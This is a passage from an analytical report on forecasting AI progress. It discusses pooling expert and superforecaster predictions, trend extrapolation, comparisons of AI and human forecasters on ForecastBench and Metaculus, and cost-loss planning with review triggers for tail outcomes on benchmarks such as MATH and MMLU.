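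Pooling limits the loss from trusting the wrong group. A pool that weights two forecasts equally gives the outcome at least half the probability that the better forecast gave it, so its penalty under the log score is at most ln 2, or 0.69, higher. On the Olympiad question, the penalties were 2.5 for the experts, 2.9 for the pool and 3.8 for the superforecasters. An analyst who knew in advance to use only the experts would have done better than the pool, but pooling gave a smaller penalty than using only the superforecasters.

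Bayes' rule could also set the weights. Starting from equal weights, the Olympiad result alone would raise the experts' weight to 79%, because they thought it 3.7 times as likely as the other group did. That is a lot of weight to base on one surprising event, so equal weights are a sensible choice until the groups have a longer record on the same questions.

Pooling the two groups' forecasts won't remove any bias they share, which is the main argument for starting from the trend instead. Neither the tournament's individual forecasters nor their medians clearly beat a rule that extended recent trends. Respondents' written explanations in the AI Digest survey also support this approach. The RE-Bench result was 1.13, and according to Epoch AI, respondents who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 relied more on past rates of improvement than the others did. Those who forecast above 1.2 tended to expect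 companies to optimise heavily for such tasks, and those who forecast below 0.9 rarely gave a substantial reason.

However, Epoch couldn't always tell which data the trend-followers had used, and different data led to different forecasts. Extending the trend also underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated the number of language-processing papers. A trend is a good first estimate, but past data give little indication of when it will break. An analyst can start with the trend, ask forecasters to justify any departure from it, and base the width of the forecast range on the past errors of similar extrapolations.

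Forecasters' accuracy on benchmark questions is weak evidence of who is right about economic effects or distant risks. The tournament found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected it later averaged +0.059, where higher is better. That difference is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, about −6 to 2, and it wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.39).

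Forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that it is several decades away. Someone like Erdil may expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but think them a poor guide to whether AI can do real jobs. RE-Bench tasks, for example, give clear feedback and involve few things happening at once, unlike research on a codebase with millions of lines. Correctly predicting RE-Bench scores therefore doesn't show that a forecaster can predict the automation of research.

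The survey's revenue forecasts were too low, and an analyst who assumed that economic effects always lag behind benchmarks would have lowered them further. She needs a separate track record for economic questions. Epoch suggests collecting more data on real-world effects so that forecasters have something to extrapolate from.

### Do AI forecasting systems change the choice?

AI systems now compete with good human forecasters on some questions. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters. Some of its questions are generated from data such as share prices, and others come from prediction platforms. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, also ranked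 above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions.

The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on today's questions. It acknowledges that this estimate grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objects that the AI systems face completely different questions. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, it also says that the resolved questions are tilted towards short horizons and routine data.

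Human and AI forecasters are easier to compare when they answer the same questions. From January to April 2026, Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on 99 questions. The professionals won by 1.25 points per question, a lead small enough that it could be luck. On a yes-or-no question, that is like giving the actual outcome 51% instead of 50%. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Astral Codex Ten interprets a separate Metaculus contest, in which an AI system came third, as a statistical tie.

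None of these results shows that AI systems set better 95th percentiles for AI progress. ForecastBench had no questions about percentiles as of July, though the institute planned to add some. The AI team did better than the professionals on numerical questions in the Metaculus tournament, but there were only 27 such questions. The platform also rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's range, so the scores leave out the worst mistakes. Most of the questions resolved within months, and forecasting that far ahead is much easier than forecasting a benchmark three years ahead.

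AI systems may also repeat human mistakes. Metaculus ran 65 systems with the same instructions, which included the advice that good forecasters favour the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sound for most questions, but in the 2019 tournament people forecast several benchmarks too low because they expected existing records to stand. Karkar and Chopra (2025) found that language models' forecasting ability varies sharply with the subject and wording of the question, so a good record on elections or share prices may not carry over to AI milestones.

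For now, AI systems are a useful addition to a pool rather than a replacement for it. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* likewise argues for combining superforecasters with AI. The Metaculus results suggest adding only a few good systems. Teams of two to ten did better than the best system alone, while much larger teams did worse because they included weaker forecasters. An organisation could also run the systems weekly to notice when a forecast is out of date, which would be expensive with a panel of experts.

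### Planning with an uncertain forecast

A decision-maker doesn't always need to know whether a forecaster is biased or overconfident. Suppose preparing for an AI capability costs *C*, and being unprepared when it arrives costs *L*. If preparation would prevent the whole loss, it's worth paying for when

*probability of arrival > C / L*

Suppose safeguards cost $1 million and being late would cost $10 million, so a planner should prepare if the chance of needing them next year is above 10%. The capability that calls for them is just above the 95th percentile of an expert's forecast for next year, which gives it a 5% chance. Taken at face value, her forecast doesn't justify the safeguards. But suppose one earlier outcome landed above her 95th percentile. If the planner had put the probability that she was overconfident at 50% before that miss, the chance is now about 17% and he should prepare.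 If he had put it at only 10%, the chance is 9.6% and the decision is close.

A planner should prepare for some outcomes beyond the stated 95th percentile when being late would do serious harm. But if being late would be only slightly worse than the burden of preparing, even a large correction to the tail won't change the decision.

A planner also has to decide how far beyond the 95th percentile to plan. One option is to take the forecasters' median for several years later and ask what would happen if AI reached that score next year. Hypermind's 2021 median for MATH in June 2025 was 52%, almost exactly the score that Minerva reached in June 2022. The median LEAP expert expected 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030, and GPT-5.2 reached it almost immediately. Planning for the medians from three to five years ahead would have covered both results or come within two points of them. This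 rule is based on two well-known surprises, so it is better suited to testing a plan than to estimating probabilities.

Review triggers can limit the damage when a forecast turns out wrong. For example, an organisation might agree to ask its forecasters for new numbers if a score passes the median of their year-end forecast before midyear, and to bring forward its safeguards if the score passes the 95th percentile. It should write down the percentiles and the responses in advance, because people can find reasons to wait after a surprise.

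On MMLU, a review triggered when scores passed the forecasters' median would have come about three months before Chinchilla's 67.5% made the forecast a tail miss. The median for June 2022 was 57.1%, and Gopher had scored 60.0% by December 2021. On MATH, the same trigger would have given no warning, because the score jumped from 6.9% to 50.3% in one step. Triggers are therefore useful when progress is steady, but people need to prepare for sudden jumps in advance.

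Even if a forecaster is calibrated, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten unrelated outcomes will land above her 95th percentile and raise a false alarm. The response to a single alarm should therefore be modest, such as a review, unless the threshold itself marks a danger.

All of this requires more than a median, but the published LEAP results give only a median for LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026. Organisers should ask forecasters for at least the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, using a tool that allows wide distributions. If a decision depends on a particular threshold, they should ask directly for the probability of passing it, because a curve fitted to a few percentiles is least reliable in the tails.

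Planners should also ask forecasters for their reasons before the outcome is known. In the AI Digest survey, only 33 of the 317 people who forecast revenue explained their numbers. The AI Futures Project found it useful to register its forecasts for 2025 in advance and compare them with what happened. It is especially useful to ask a forecaster what would have to happen for the outcome to exceed her 95th percentile. If she answers that a company would have to train a large model on mathematical text, and one is already doing so, planners can ask her to reconsider her forecast before the result arrives.
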